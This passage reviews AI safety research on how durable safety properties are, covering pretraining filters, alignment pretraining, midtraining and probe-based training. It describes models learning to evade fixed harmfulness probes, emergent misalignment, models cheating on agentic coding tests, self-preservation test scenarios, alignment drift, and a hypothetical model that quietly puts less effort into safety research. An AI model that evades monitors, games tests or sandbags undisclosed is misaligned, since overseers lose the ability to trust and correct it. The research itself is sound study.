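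Even so, the experiment shows that a simulated run must also specify what the attacker does to the weights before training starts. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no information about the hazardous task and still learns it in a single step, so even a developer who has filtered the data perfectly has to measure how quickly the model can learn what was left out.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

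Filtering can be much less durable than the *Deep Ignorance* result suggests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of these documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They never simulated a fine-tuning attack.

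The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For each model, the attacker used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, was applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
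|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20, and the advantage grew with size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 70 steps of the attack on *Deep Ignorance*, and filtering alone lasted the equivalent of about three. The two measures differ, because a model may learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. On medical questions, the suppressed model still trailed the filtered one after the longest attack. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the biology that Glarou and Jaggi kept, so the filtered models may have had less to learn. Either way, a developer can't apply a durability figure from one subject to another.

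### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Alignment pretraining tries to shape a model's behaviour through its pretraining data, much as filtering that data limits the model's knowledge. The data includes a great deal of text about AI, including stories in which it deceives people or seizes power, and models trained on this text may come to behave like the AI it describes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each costing about $35,000 to train.

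They wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. Other language models generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The AI acted well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Whichever set a model was trained on made up about 1% of its pretraining text. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

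| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with misaligned documents also ended up better than the ordinary one, which the theory doesn't predict. The added text lowered average scores on general tests by two to four points.

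The effect survived post-training of this size, which is a demanding proxy for later training. Tice and colleagues then simulated a customer's harmless fine-tuning by training the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where they were after post-training.

An early draft had reported the opposite, that about 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning returned the ordinary model and the one with misaligned documents to their behaviour before post-training. The researchers withdrew the finding when a longer run on a slightly different mixture didn't reproduce it. Harmless fine-tuning may still have this effect on other models, but the study no longer supports the idea. The longer run also doesn't show that the aligned documents made post-training behaviour last, because the models without them kept theirs too.

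The property did break under a harsher proxy, in which Tice and colleagues used LoRA to train the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This happened in every model, and no type of pretraining text consistently protected against it.

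### The same documents in a larger pipeline

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and tested only choices between two written options. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, addresses both limitations. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained two copies on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on those about aligned AI and the other on those about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage, which is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

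The three models still finished in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller and all three scored well. The gap was smaller again on the textbook questions and largely disappeared on seven conversation tests, which covered topics including deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The aligned documents gave better results than the misaligned ones on the blackmail test but worse results on a test of concern for human well-being. The three averages did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

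The effect outlasted reinforcement learning, but only on questions close to the added text. A developer who had tested only with those questions would have concluded that the model's alignment was durable and general. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents should be added earlier and include more than fictional scenarios. Both models trained on documents about AI did at least as well as the third model on every conversation test, so the subject of the documents may matter more than the behaviour they describe.

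### Training against internal probes

A safety property that was never trained against a proxy can also fail under mild later training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and detect harmful content. The researchers took a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed and trained it with LoRA until the probes classed its activations as harmless. When they kept the probes fixed, the model learned to evade them and kept giving harmful answers. When they used a set of 16 probes and updated them after every step, the model's StrongREJECT score on direct requests fell from 0.76 to 0.05. It seldom refused outright. For example, one such model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

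These models looked robust at first. When an attacker wrote the opening words of the answer, the model trained on 16 updated probes scored 0.07, while the ordinary Llama model scored 0.59. A second attempt to remove refusals hardly changed the probe-trained model's score but raised the ordinary model's from 0.09 to 0.76.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 400 conversations for 75 steps. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, averaged over three seeds, for different shares of harmful conversations. The researchers had trained the second and third models against 16 probes, which they either updated after each step or replaced with new ones.

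| Model | Before | None harmful | 20% harmful | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Updated probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Replaced probes | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Further training on harmless data alone destroyed the protection. A model trained against a single probe that was replaced after each step went from 0.08 to 0.91. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the safety training was a small LoRA change to a model that complied with everything, and that further training overrode it. A filtered model differs because it has no earlier hazardous knowledge for further training to restore.

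The ranking also depends on the proxy. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model with updated probes was somewhat safer than ordinary Llama, but after fine-tuning on harmless data it was far less safe. Harmful fine-tuning is usually the harsher test, so a developer might reasonably have run only that test and picked the wrong model for ordinary customers.

### Laboratories that keep training

A laboratory may modify its own model dozens of times, whereas an outside attacker may fine-tune it once. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask whether small changes could add up to misalignment. Under their alignment drift hypothesis, if the measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developer selects for alignment at every stage. They count changes to an agent's long-term memory as modifications, and no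 fine-tuning proxy represents those changes.

In this argument, alignment is like the heat in a warm pot in a cold room, because both are unusual states that random changes tend to undo. A developer can counter this by correcting every model that a lie detector flags. But models whose misalignment escapes the detector are never corrected, so they become more common. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model trained too long on a fixed reward eventually finds answers that score well without being good. The fixed probes in the previous experiment failed in much the same way.

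Clymer and colleagues also give the main objection, which is that misalignment hidden from every test is an unusual state too, so random changes have no obvious reason to lead there. The hypothesis needs an asymmetry, such as many more goals being compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, and they know of no test of that claim. They add that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly reasons benignly. The misalignment they have seen in practice looks like characters from the pretraining text or behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded, not goals that a model acquired by chance.

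Drift might also be too slow to matter. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, each had its own chance of drifting and of being caught. Selection removed the agents that drifted quickly, so alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The decline was much faster when few of the initial agents drifted slowly. In a second simulation, each correction also made the detector a little less accurate, and alignment eventually collapsed unless the penalty for damaging the detector was large enough.

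Their experiment on real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o-mini, then tested them on emails in which acting legally or honestly conflicted with self-preservation. The Llama model hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the hypothesis, and they could not explain why the two models differed. They guess that the hypothesis is either inaccurate or harmless.

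Even if safety properties do not drift, a laboratory has reason to test sequences of updates, because small risks accumulate. Even 59 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate just under 5% per update, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent updates is about 92%. Testing after every update helps because the laboratory can repair the failures it finds, but only if the test measures what has changed.

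Suppose reinforcement learning gradually led a model to put less effort into safety research than into other work, and the model did not disclose this. StrongREJECT and WMDP would not detect the change, because the model would not be complying with dangerous requests or regaining hazardous knowledge. More simulated runs wouldn't help unless the developer also measured effort. The developer could do this by presenting the same kind of task as safety research and as ordinary work, then comparing the results at several points during training.
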